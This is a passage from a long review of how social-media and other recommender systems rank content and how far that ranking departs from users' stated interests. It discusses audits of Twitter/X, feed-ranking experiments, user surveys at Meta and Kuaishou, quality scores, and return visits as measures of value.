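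The random assignment makes it fairly certain that the campaign increased viewing, but the explanation is less certain. Luo and colleagues support it with changes in what the feed showed afterwards and with differences between users who had seen more and fewer such videos before. This evidence helps to separate the recommender's learning from the persuasive effect of the videos. Whether someone had wanted celebrity videos all along or acquired the taste that week is harder to tell, since they would watch more of them afterwards in both cases. The same difficulty affects any attempt to find user tampering in a platform's records, because a feed that moves toward celebrities or angrier politics may be changing its users' tastes or adjusting to tastes they already had.

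Even if the demand was there all along, the outcome wasn't what the platform wanted, which was for users to watch less at 3 a.m. for their own good. It expressed this goal as a temporary boost for certain videos and let the recommender learn from the response. Unless the ranking score also counted sleep, the recommender would treat a viewer who stayed up to watch the reminders as a success.

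## Measurements of the gap on working platforms

Researchers can measure the gap between a platform's ranking and its users' interests by asking people about particular items and checking whether the ranking favours the ones they say they want. Viewing records alone aren't enough, because they don't show whether people were glad to have watched something.

Suppose a person gives a post 1 if they want to see posts like it, 0 if they are indifferent, and −1 if they would rather not. Let R be the posts at the top of that person's ranked feed, and B the posts that a simpler rule would have put there. Then

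gain from ranking = average score of R − average score of B

If ten ranked posts get five 1s, three 0s and two −1s, their average is 0.3. If the ten posts from the simpler rule get six 1s, two 0s and two −1s, their average is 0.4, so the ranking has made the feed worse by 0.1 points per post.

Without the baseline B, we could learn little about the ranking from the scores, since someone who dislikes half their feed may just follow accounts they have grown tired of. Researchers usually take B from the reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. That feed depends on whom the user chose to follow and not on the company's predictions.

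### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023, about a month before the company published its ranking formula. The researchers recruited 806 people in the United States through a website that pays people to take surveys. Everyone used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets, excluding adverts, from each person's ranked feed, covering the screen so nobody could read them in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

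Participants then read both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they "want to be shown tweets like" it when using Twitter, with yes, indifferent and no as the possible answers. Participants also judged which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they rated how partisan it was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

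The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD) of the answers for the chronological feed.

| What participants reported | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Wanting tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
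| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |

Twitter's ranking scored slightly higher, by 0.06 SD, on whether people wanted the tweets. The answers run from −1 to 1, so their standard deviation can't be more than 1, and the gain is equivalent to at most six tweets in a hundred moving from "indifferent" to "yes". The loss on political tweets is equivalent to at most 18 in a hundred moving from "indifferent" to "no".

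Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. If time were a good measure of what people want, one would expect the ranked tweets to have a clearer lead in the survey too. However, the comparison favored the chronological feed, because people had chosen every account in it, while the ranked feed also included tweets from strangers.

Readers of the ranked feed felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a company testing for retention would avoid a feed that upset its users. More anger doesn't by itself show that the feed served people badly, since someone may want to read an angry tweet about a real injustice. But for political tweets, where anger rose most, people also said they wanted the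 ranked tweets less.

The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and they got similar results when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets instead. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), who also audited Twitter that winter, found in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* that the algorithm cut the visibility of tweets without any likes by 88% and raised that of most retweeted ones by around 75%. They counted likes and retweets weeks after publication, so the promotion itself must have produced some of them. Their figures confirm that the feed followed engagement, but they don't measure whether users were pleased with the result.

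The participants in Milli and colleagues' audit were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they may have tired of answering the same questions about each of twenty tweets. The audit also measured the ranking model at only one point in time, and X has since replaced that model.

### Ranking by the answers themselves

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. For each participant, they ordered the roughly twenty tweets from both feeds with "yes" answers first and "no" answers last, broke ties at random, and kept the top ten.

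The researchers built this feed from readers' answers, so it was bound to do best on stated preference. The results on tone are more informative. The feed's tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's ranking, and readers' emotions differed in the same way. It was also less partisan and had fewer tweets attacking the other side.

However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. Readers of only this feed would see a calmer discussion, mostly because fewer people in it disagreed with them. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the feed made no significant difference to how people felt about either side.

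Whether this counts against the feed depends on whose interests are at stake. Leaving out opponents who annoy users is a success if the aim is to satisfy their stated preferences, but a failure if they, or society, would be better off if they understood the other side. Milli and colleagues found a partial solution by changing how the feed broke ties, which were common because there were only three possible answers. When the feed ranked the less hostile of the tied tweets higher, hostility fell a great deal without a rise in the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

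The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A real platform could search a much larger pool, which might include civil tweets from opponents that people would be happy to read. But it would have to predict the answers, whereas the simulation used the answers themselves. If predictions correlate with the answers at only 0.2, as one platform reported, the improvement in stated preference would be roughly a fifth as large under the bell-curve assumption.

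*Automating Automaticity* (2023), by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan, found the opposite effect on in-group content. According to Milli and colleagues, the paper found that ranking by engagement on Facebook increased people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced it. Agan and colleagues argue that algorithms that learn from quick, automatic behaviour pick up the biases that come with it.

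Milli and colleagues suggest that political bias may be more deliberate than racial or religious bias. People who react faster to posts by members of their own race may not want their feed to favor those posts, but many would willingly tell a researcher that they don't want to hear from the other party. Another possible explanation is that people answer surveys to look good, and preferring one's own party is more respectable than preferring one's own race. If so, answers about race would be a less reliable guide to what people want than answers about politics.

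### When companies take the ranking away

The main evidence for engagement ranking is that people use a service less without it. Cunningham and colleagues collect the public figures. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, a roughly chronological feed reduced the time people spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, averaged over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. In an earlier Facebook test, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the test ended.

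Such large and lasting drops deserve to be taken seriously because opening an app is more deliberate than watching one more video, so people who come back less often have probably found the service less worthwhile in some respect. Many people follow far more accounts than they can keep up with, and a feed that shows only the newest posts will bury a friend's wedding photos under whatever a newspaper published in the last hour.

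But these figures don't measure what users value. In the model with two decision-makers, time spent can rise while the user's utility falls. A chronological feed may also run out of new posts from the accounts someone follows, which gives them a reason to stop, while a ranked feed can keep adding posts by strangers. Twitter's chronological group would have welcomed some of the tweets they didn't see and found others a waste of time, but a count of impressions doesn't distinguish between them.

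The companies also did not compare pure engagement ranking with a purely chronological feed. The ranked feeds used many terms besides predicted engagement, and the chronological ones usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety. Even so, the chronological feeds in the 2020 experiments had more posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because removing the ranking also removed its quality terms. Users may therefore have spent less time on these feeds partly because they contained more low-quality posts, and that part of the drop is not evidence in favour of ranking by clicks.

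A later experiment on X shows how far use can diverge from what people have chosen. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. X let people choose their feed, with the ranked one as the default, and 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

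Those people had actively chosen to do without the ranking. When the researchers moved some of them to the ranked feed, their engagement rose by 0.14 SD compared with those who stayed. About 82% of those who were moved used X at least as much as before, against 77% of those who stayed. The engagement figures fit two explanations equally well. These users may have discovered that they liked the ranked feed, or they may have been avoiding it because they knew it would hold their attention.

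The same experiment showed that a chronological feed, the usual baseline, partly reflects what the ranking has shown someone in the past. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, whom X's algorithm was promoting. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't switched. An audit that uses a chronological feed as a baseline may therefore miss some of the ranking's influence, because that influence is present in both feeds.

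### Asking whether posts are good for the world

Facebook surveyed users about particular posts, and one survey asked whether a post was "good for the world" or "bad for the world". A 2020 internal analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, found that posts with very high reach got fewer "good" and more "bad" answers than average, especially those in the top 1 or 2% by reach.

Companies usually give such surveys to a random sample of users. The answers may therefore represent ordinary users better than likes and comments do, since most of those come from a small and unusually active group.

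Still, the finding is only a correlation. Posts can reach many people because the ranking favours them, because a famous person wrote them, or because other users shared them. The survey also measures what users think is good for everyone, which may differ from what they want to see and from what benefits them. A person can enjoy a cruel joke about a politician and want more like it, yet admit that it is bad for the world.

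A 2018 claim by Mark Zuckerberg bears more directly on users' own preferences. He wrote that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He was well placed to know this, and it was awkward for him to admit. But Facebook has changed its ranking many times since then.

### Whether X promotes what its users care about

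Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their general values instead of about individual posts. X's former head of product appears to have been responding to this study when he blamed the reply predictor for ragebait. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X rated how important they found 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as caring, tradition and the security of society. A language model then judged which of these values each post in their feeds expressed.

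For each person, the researchers compared a ranking of the 19 values by how much the person cared about each one with a ranking by how strongly X's algorithm promoted posts expressing it. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's promotion of those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's values. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a second study. Both groups overestimated how well the algorithm matched their values.

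A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it describes only how the algorithm reweights posts from followed accounts, which already suit the user. Even if the reweighting works slightly against the user's values, the feed can still match them overall. People also may not want to read about everything they value. Someone may care deeply about nature but use X to follow football. Milli and colleagues' question about each tweet comes closer to measuring what people want from a feed, but the values measured in this study are less likely to depend on a passing mood.

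Epstein and colleagues looked for the cause in users' behaviour. The posts people liked and reposted correlated with their values at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were close to zero, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, yet X gave predicted replies a much higher weight than predicted likes. The researchers suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, the ranking algorithm counts those replies as interest, and people are then shown more posts they object to.

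Such a loop would explain why Democrats fared worse on a platform where conservative posts attract much of the engagement. But the evidence on individual replies is thin. The data include 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these engagements, about 65, were replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Changing the ranking on live feeds

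Audits compare feeds that already exist. To learn what a different ranking would do, researchers have to show it to people, and browser extensions let them do this without a platform's permission. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, which had 9,386 participants and ran for about six months around the American election of November 2024. The extension intercepted the posts that Facebook, X and Reddit were about to display, sent them to the researchers' server, and displayed the altered feed.

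A control group kept the platforms' own ranking. The others got one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned
- doing the same while moving down insults and moral outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing them with political posts that a language model expected both sides to find valuable
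- adding news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets

The main goal was to reduce affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. The difference shrank by an average of 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades.

However, users with altered feeds rated their own experience slightly worse. They scored 0.038 SD lower than the control group on four survey questions about good and bad experiences on social media in the previous two weeks. The largest drops came from adding news (0.068 SD) and challenging stereotypes (0.064 SD). The ranking that moved insults down had no significant effect on experience. When the rankings were tested separately, only that one and the one that added news significantly reduced polarisation.

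Nobody knows why those two rankings did worse. Stray and colleagues point out that bad news is unpleasant to read, and that both rankings added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, perhaps in place of posts they valued. The effects are tiny, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The extension also didn't affect people's phones, so a platform that made the same changes everywhere might see larger effects. Still, two of the five rankings seem to have made people's own experience a little worse even though all five served a public goal, which is a reason not to assume that every ranking with a better goal than engagement will please users more.

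Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already maximized time spent, a change made for another purpose should have reduced it. X was apparently not at that maximum, at least on computers, so it could have changed its feed somewhat without losing time. The extra time was not necessarily well spent, and the result can't show whether people on X enjoyed it, because Stray and colleagues pooled the questions about experience across platforms.

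An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, came closer to giving users what they ask for. It showed posts with anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party lower in the feed. Participants in Milli and colleagues' audit often said they didn't want such posts. Polarisation fell by 2.1 degrees, and according to Milli and colleagues, people liked and shared posts as much as before. Neither experiment ranked a live feed by each user's own answers, which would directly test the simulated feed.

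### What people gain by leaving

Economists have also paid people to deactivate their accounts. In the experiment mentioned at the start, four weeks away from social media improved people's well-being. Gauthier and colleagues write that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. During the 2020 election, it also seemed to reduce support for Donald Trump, though that result did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

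These experiments compare a service with no service at all. Let W be a person's well-being under each condition. Then

W(no account) − W(ranked feed) = [W(no account) − W(chronological feed)] + [W(chronological feed) − W(ranked feed)]

A deactivation experiment measures the left-hand side, but only the last bracket is about the ranking.

Gauthier and colleagues estimated the last bracket on X. The well-being of people who moved from the ranked to the chronological feed changed by about −0.01 SD, which was not significant. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range of about −0.05 to +0.03, so any benefit from switching was probably very small. Stray and colleagues altered feeds for six months and also found no detectable effect on well-being.

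If the same holds for Facebook, most of what people gained by leaving it came from something other than the order of the posts. It might not, since these were different platforms in different years, and about 15% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants didn't report keeping to their assigned feed most of the time. A chronological feed is also only one alternative to a platform's own ranking, and a ranking designed for well-being might do better than either.

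The payments also don't show how much people value the ranking. If someone wouldn't give up Facebook for a month for less than $100, that suggests they value the service, but they might value it for the group that organises their child's football matches. They might also prefer a different ranking. Similarly, the experiment in which people limited their own screen time revealed overuse but didn't show how much of it the ranking caused.

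### Shopping and travel

There is much less evidence of this kind outside social media, and what there is looks better for personalisation. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues that compared personalised rankings with a bestseller list that was the same for everyone. Personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to people and what they pay for it, though some people gained much more than others.

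Economists normally infer consumer surplus from people's choices, so this estimate relies on revealed preference as much as watch time does. The assumption that choices reveal preferences is probably safer in a shop, because buying a sofa takes money and some thought, whereas the next video may start automatically. A bestseller list is also a weak baseline because it isn't personalized, while a chronological feed at least depends on whom the user follows.

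Uğurel and Yabe's own subject is apps that suggest places to go. Here, the recommender can leave someone worse off even if it judges their tastes perfectly, because they have to travel before they find out whether the place was worth it. The net utility of an outing is

U = V − C + ε

where V is the benefit of the activity, C is the cost of getting there and back in time and money, and ε is a random term for everything the model leaves out. They argue that existing systems mostly respond to signals related to V and know little about C.

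They propose two tests that a recommendation should pass. The first requires a high enough probability that U is at least zero. The second requires expected regret to be small, where regret is the difference between the best available U and the U of the recommended place. If no place passes both tests, the app may recommend nothing, which the textbook formula doesn't allow.

Suppose a famous restaurant across town has a benefit of 10 and a travel cost of 8, while a café around the corner has a benefit of 6 and a cost of 1. An app that ranks by benefit picks the restaurant, which has a net utility of 2, over the café, which has a net utility of 5. If ε follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the restaurant has an 84% chance of being worth the trip, so it passes the first test at a threshold of 80%. Without the random terms, its regret is 3, so it fails the second test if the maximum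 allowed regret is 1.

Uğurel and Yabe describe the second test as a comparison with what the person would have chosen unaided, but their formula compares against the best of all available places. That is a stricter standard, because people don't know every café nearby. An app that followed the formula might withhold a suggestion better than anything the person would have found alone.

The researchers try both tests on simulated travellers, because on a real platform nobody can observe the evening a person would have had without the recommendation. In a simulation they know exactly what each outing is worth to each traveller, since they wrote the preferences themselves. Because those preferences are invented, the simulation can't show how often real apps recommend outings that people would enjoy less than staying home.

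## Adding surveys, quality scores and long-term return to the function

A company can't observe the evening someone would have had without its app, but it can ask people what they thought of the items they saw. It can also rate the items themselves, or check whether people come back. Companies have tried all of these as repairs, usually by adding terms to the weighted sum of predicted actions:

score(c, s) = Σ over a of w(a) × P(a | c, s) + w₁ × P(good answer | c, s) + w₂ × quality(s) + w₃ × P(return | c, s)

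Each new term needs data, a way to turn the data into a number for every candidate item, and a weight. The quality term doesn't depend on the user c, because an item's quality score is the same for everyone.

### Asking a few people and predicting everyone's answers

YouTube asks a sample of viewers what they thought of a video, then trains a model on their answers to predict what everyone else would have said. Facebook has done the same with a question about whether a post was worth the person's time. Surveys like these, which ask about one specific item, are called item-level surveys. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with seven platforms, five of which were using them.

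Because the company picks the respondents at random, people can't easily organise to inflate the answers, as they can with likes and comments. A survey can also answer questions that behaviour leaves open. If someone likes a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony, the log doesn't show whether they care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

Survey answers are scarce, however. Li, He and colleagues report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) that Kuaishou puts a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and that people click on fewer than 2% of those. At these rates, 100 million views produce fewer than 10,000 answers. The ranker therefore has to use a predicted answer for nearly every pair of person and video.

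One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. If both follow a bell curve, an item whose predicted answer is 3 standard deviations above average (the top one or two in a thousand) has an expected answer only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Individual answers vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²), or about 0.98, so there is a 27% chance that the person will like the item less than an average one.

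A feed contains many items, though. If the errors are independent, the average answer for ten such items still has an expected value of 0.6, but its standard deviation is only about 0.31, so the chance that the ten together are worse than average falls to roughly 3%. Weak predictions can therefore improve a feed a good deal, unless the errors all go the same way, as they might if the model overrates a whole subject. Several platforms told the workshop that one survey model could work better for some subjects than for others, for example cats and politics.

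Some recent models predict survey answers better than earlier ones. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Meta converts each answer to a yes or no and trains a small model to predict it, using inputs that include the main ranker's predictions of what the person will do. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost in the final score, and those with a low predicted match rank lower.

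According to Meta, the new model classifies 71.5% of answers correctly, compared with 59.5% for its earlier rules of thumb. Precision, the share of predicted matches that people confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the model found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. These figures imply that about 39% of the answers were yes, so someone who always predicted "no" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rules. They also imply a correlation between prediction and answer of about 0.14 for the old rules and 0.41 for the new model, so Meta apparently knew very little about which videos matched people's interests before it surveyed them.

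Kuaishou's ranker learns continuously from a stream of views, and if ten thousand survey answers go into the same training run as a hundred million views, the views determine almost everything the network learns. Li and colleagues therefore reserved part of the network for the answers, and training on clicks and watch time can't change that part. The main ranker takes its output as an input. They also added a training penalty for pairs of videos where one was rated satisfying and the other unsatisfying. The penalty pushes the main ranker to put the satisfying video higher, and pushes harder when the ranker separates the two less clearly than the part trained on answers does.

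Both companies report improvements on their own surveys. In a test with over 10 million users, Meta got 5.4% more high ratings and 6.84% fewer low ones. In a week-long test in two parts of Kuaishou's service, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%. Each company trained its ranker to get good answers to a survey question, then evaluated it with the same question. A different question, or the same one asked a week later, would have been a harder test.

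Engagement also rose by 5.2% at Meta, and watch time rose by about half a percent at Kuaishou. These gains make the change easy for a company to accept, but they also raise doubt about how much the surveys add. People who answered "satisfied" had also watched and interacted with the video more than usual, which Li and colleagues treat as a sign that the answers are valid. To that extent, the answers repeat what was already in the behavioural data. A survey is most useful when someone watches to the end and then says they're dissatisfied, and average gains don't show how the new rankers treat such videos. Kuaishou's questionnaire also appears only after seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses people who disliked a video enough to skip it immediately.

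Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had found large differences in the answers between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also had trouble getting people to answer below 4 on five-point scales. "Worth your time" is a low bar, since people can say yes to both a mildly amusing post and the best thing they have read all month. YouTube once addressed this by offering one negative option and four positive ones, the highest being "absolutely outstanding".

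A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it expects. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. That would have let Facebook demote misinformation and cite its users' answers as the reason. The policy may have been sensible, but the survey would reflect the company's judgement at least as much as its users'.

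There is less evidence about effects other than better survey answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, though other models weren't. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence about this.

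### Quality scores and the trouble with short tests

Some quality scores come from paid raters and others from classifiers trained on labelled examples. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Simple rules can also work. Facebook has used a "click gap" score that considers how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook, because a site with few other readers may owe its audience to Facebook's ranking.

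Another sign of quality is that an item appeals to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that drew it from only one side. Twitter used a similar principle for the notes that users write to correct misleading tweets. It favoured notes that people on both sides of a disagreement rated as helpful, and found that readers considered these notes more helpful. This kind of score still depends on engagement, but a post can't do well on it by appealing to only one side.

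Companies often find that low-quality items get more engagement, so they usually lose some clicks when they add a quality term. The loss may be temporary. YouTube's watch time fell for a few weeks after it demoted tabloid-style videos and then recovered, and Facebook's two-year test of removing quality terms also suggested that the loss doesn't last.

One explanation is that people change what they watch immediately but change how often they open the app slowly. Suppose that demoting bad videos cuts viewing per visit by 0.85% on the first day and leaves it there. Visits gradually become more frequent as people notice that the service has improved, and after t days they are up by

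1.2% × (1 − e^(−t/60))

| Time since the change | Viewing per visit | Visits | Total viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | −0.85% | +0.02% | −0.83% |
| 2 weeks | −0.85% | +0.25% | −0.60% |
| 3 weeks | −0.85% | +0.35% | −0.50% |
| 3 months | −0.85% | +0.93% | +0.08% |
| Eventually | −0.85% | +1.20% | +0.35% |

These numbers are invented to reproduce the pattern YouTube saw. A two-week test would measure the whole loss but only about a fifth of the benefit. Running it on ten times as many people would make the result more precise, but it would still miss most of the benefit.

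Even a long test on a small group of users doesn't measure how creators would respond to a full launch. If 1% of users get a feed without clickbait, publishers still earn almost as much from clickbait as before and keep making it. Some publishers may change what they make once everyone has the new feed, so the small test probably understates the effect of adding a quality term.

Logs can also mislead companies about the trade-off because they cover only the items that the ranker showed. Imagine a pool with equal numbers of items for each combination of high or low quality and high or low engagement, so that quality and engagement are unrelated. A ranker that adds the two together drops only the items that are low on both. In the resulting feed, all of the low-quality items have high engagement but only half of the high-quality items do, so anyone who studies only the feed will conclude that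 low-quality items are more engaging. Participants in the workshop knew about this bias and still thought that the negative relationship between quality and engagement was real and often large.

Survey terms may have some of the same effects as quality scores. Meta's interest model reduced violations of the company's content rules by 0.34%, although the survey covered only interests.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

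A company can also keep its behavioural data and change how it interprets them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as psychologists treat intelligence, as something nobody can observe directly but that affects what people do. Each time someone sees an item, a hidden variable V is 1 if they value it and 0 if they don't. In place of a weighted sum of actions, the ranking then uses

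P(V = 1 | everything the person did with the item)

Behaviour alone can't determine V, because logs record what people did but not which actions express value. Milli and her co-authors therefore have to assume what one action means, and they call this action the *anchor*. They tested the method on Twitter's notifications about recommended tweets, where people can click "See less often". They assumed that nobody who clicks this button values the tweet.

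To see what this assumption makes possible, suppose people click the button on 1% of notifications and value half of all notifications. All the clicks come from the half they don't value, so the rate there is 2%. If people who reply to a tweet click the button only 0.5% of the time, then a quarter of the tweets with replies weren't valued, and a reply implies a 75% chance of value. In general,

P(V = 0 | behaviour) = P(button | behaviour) / P(button | V = 0)

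This works only if people who don't value a tweet are equally likely to click the button whatever else they've done. But people often open a tweet to find out what it is and then ask for fewer like it, so those who open it are more likely to click. If 1.5% of those who open a notification click the button, the formula implies that 75% of opened tweets are unwanted, which would make opening a tweet evidence against valuing it. Milli and her co-authors got this kind of result from Twitter's data. Their first workable version put the chance that a user valued a tweet at 0.5 before any action and 0.44 after they opened the notification.

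They solved this by letting the rate of button clicks depend on whether the person had opened the tweet. To do so, they needed to know how often people open tweets they don't value, which they estimated from notifications that Twitter had sent at random. Suppose people open 6% of the random notifications and 10% of those the algorithm chose. If they value none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, then 3 of every 10 opened tweets in the chosen set are unwanted, and an opened tweet has a 70% chance of being valued. The button rate is 1.5% for all opened tweets, so it is 1.5% / 0.3 = 5% for the unwanted ones. Everyone who replied had opened the tweet, and the button rate among them is 0.5%, so the chance that they didn't value it is 0.5% / 5%, or 10%, and the chance that they did is 90%.

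Milli and her co-authors prove that this kind of calculation gives a unique answer under three assumptions about the anchor:

- whatever else a person has done, the chance of clicking the button depends on whether they value the item;
- the button comes last, so clicking it doesn't lead to other actions;
- once someone has clicked it, the actions that led up to the click reveal nothing more about value.

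The last assumption holds automatically if nobody who clicks the button values the tweet. The company also has to supply the share of items that people value, which mostly rescales the scores. It has to assume that people value none of the randomly sent notifications, which seems too pessimistic, since some users must have valued some of them.

In the full model, the chance of value was 0.69 after opening a notification, 0.77 after watching a video, and 0.93 after replying. The model also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. Spending a lot of time in the app was strong evidence of value for someone who had come in through the notification (0.91), but not for someone who was already in the app (0.64).

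The figure for replies looks suspicious, given later evidence that X's reply predictor was a major source of ragebait. The method treats replies as a good sign if people who reply rarely click "See less often". But someone in the middle of an argument may not want fewer such tweets, or may be too busy replying to look for the button. The figure is for notifications, not the main feed, so it may be right for the tweets it covers. Still, the model cannot detect any difference in how angry repliers use the button, because its structure assumes there is none.

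Milli and colleagues tested only whether the results made sense, such as whether a retweet implied more value than a click. They chose not to report effects on engagement because they were trying to measure something else. They recommend that a company also compare the results with survey answers and check whether more users complain or leave after it adopts the new measure.

### Return visits as evidence of value

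Return visits should be better evidence of value than viewing time, because opening an app is the more deliberate choice. A recommender can use them by giving more weight to actions that correlate with later return. Workshop participants agreed that these tend to be actions that take effort or intention, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author.

Agarwal and colleagues have proposed using return visits to separate utility from engagement. A simple version of the idea starts from the observation that a cliffhanger can bring someone back tomorrow, while a programme that taught them something might bring them back next week. Suppose an item raises the rate at which a person visits by

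s × e^(−t) + u × e^(−t/10)

extra visits per day, t days later. The first part is a pull that fades within days and the second is a benefit that fades over weeks.

| | s | u | Extra visits per day after 1 day | After 7 days | Total extra visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffhanger | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Good documentary | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

Anyone who looks only at the next day's visits will prefer the cliffhanger. A company that recorded enough visits over several weeks could estimate s and u separately for each kind of content and rank by u. If impulses really do fade faster, the timing of visits can separate them from considered interest, which session lengths couldn't do in the model with two decision-makers.

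Long-term return is an imperfect measure of u because habits also last for weeks. If a matching game gets someone used to opening an app on the bus, their extra visits will look like evidence of u. Allcott and colleagues found that people paid little attention to how their current use was forming habits, so their later visits needn't reflect any judgement that the app is worthwhile.

*Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, combines return visits with surveys. Right after a video, the researchers asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They asked other people the "worth your time" question or the one about interests. They collected almost 200,000 answers in 18 countries, then predicted whether each person would come back to watch recommended videos the next day. A model that used the person's past behaviour was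 right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

A single video is a tiny part of anyone's experience, so we shouldn't expect an opinion about it to predict much. It would therefore be rash to conclude that people don't come back for things that were worth their time. Surprisingly, the question about returning added five percentage points. The most likely reason is that people answered it partly by reporting their plans and routines, so Meta learned more about them than about the video. If so, videos with high predicted answers won't necessarily bring anyone back.

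The live test fits this reading. Meta trained a model to predict p, the chance that a person would say they were likely to return, and adjusted the ranking score as follows:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus;
- if p is below 0.38, subtract an amount proportional to 0.38 − p;
- otherwise leave the score alone.

Bakhshi and colleagues set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the demoted videos would actually have got a negative answer, so about 40% were demoted by mistake. After 14 days, people reported less content and clicked "not interested" less often. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026%. The term therefore removed some videos that people disliked but barely achieved its purpose of getting them to come back more often. Two weeks is a short time for such a change to work, as YouTube's experience with tabloid-style videos suggests, and Bakhshi and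 colleagues do not claim any long-run benefit.

Retention also can't rise for someone who already opens an app every day, however much the feed improves, so a company that maximises daily users will learn mostly from people who use the app occasionally. The heaviest users, who are more likely to be overusing it, hardly affect the measure unless they quit.

For some services, such as job sites and dating apps, return visits indicate failure. Griffith, an engineer who built a recommender for a job site, points out in the blog post *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* that a good recommendation there makes the next one unnecessary, whereas a person who logs in every month is still looking for work.

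### Classifiers for particular values

Quality scores are part of a wider practice that Stray, Vendrov and colleagues call values engineering in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021). A company notices a problem and gives it a name, such as clickbait. It then collects examples that people have labelled, trains a classifier to recognise more of them, and uses the classifier to change what people see.

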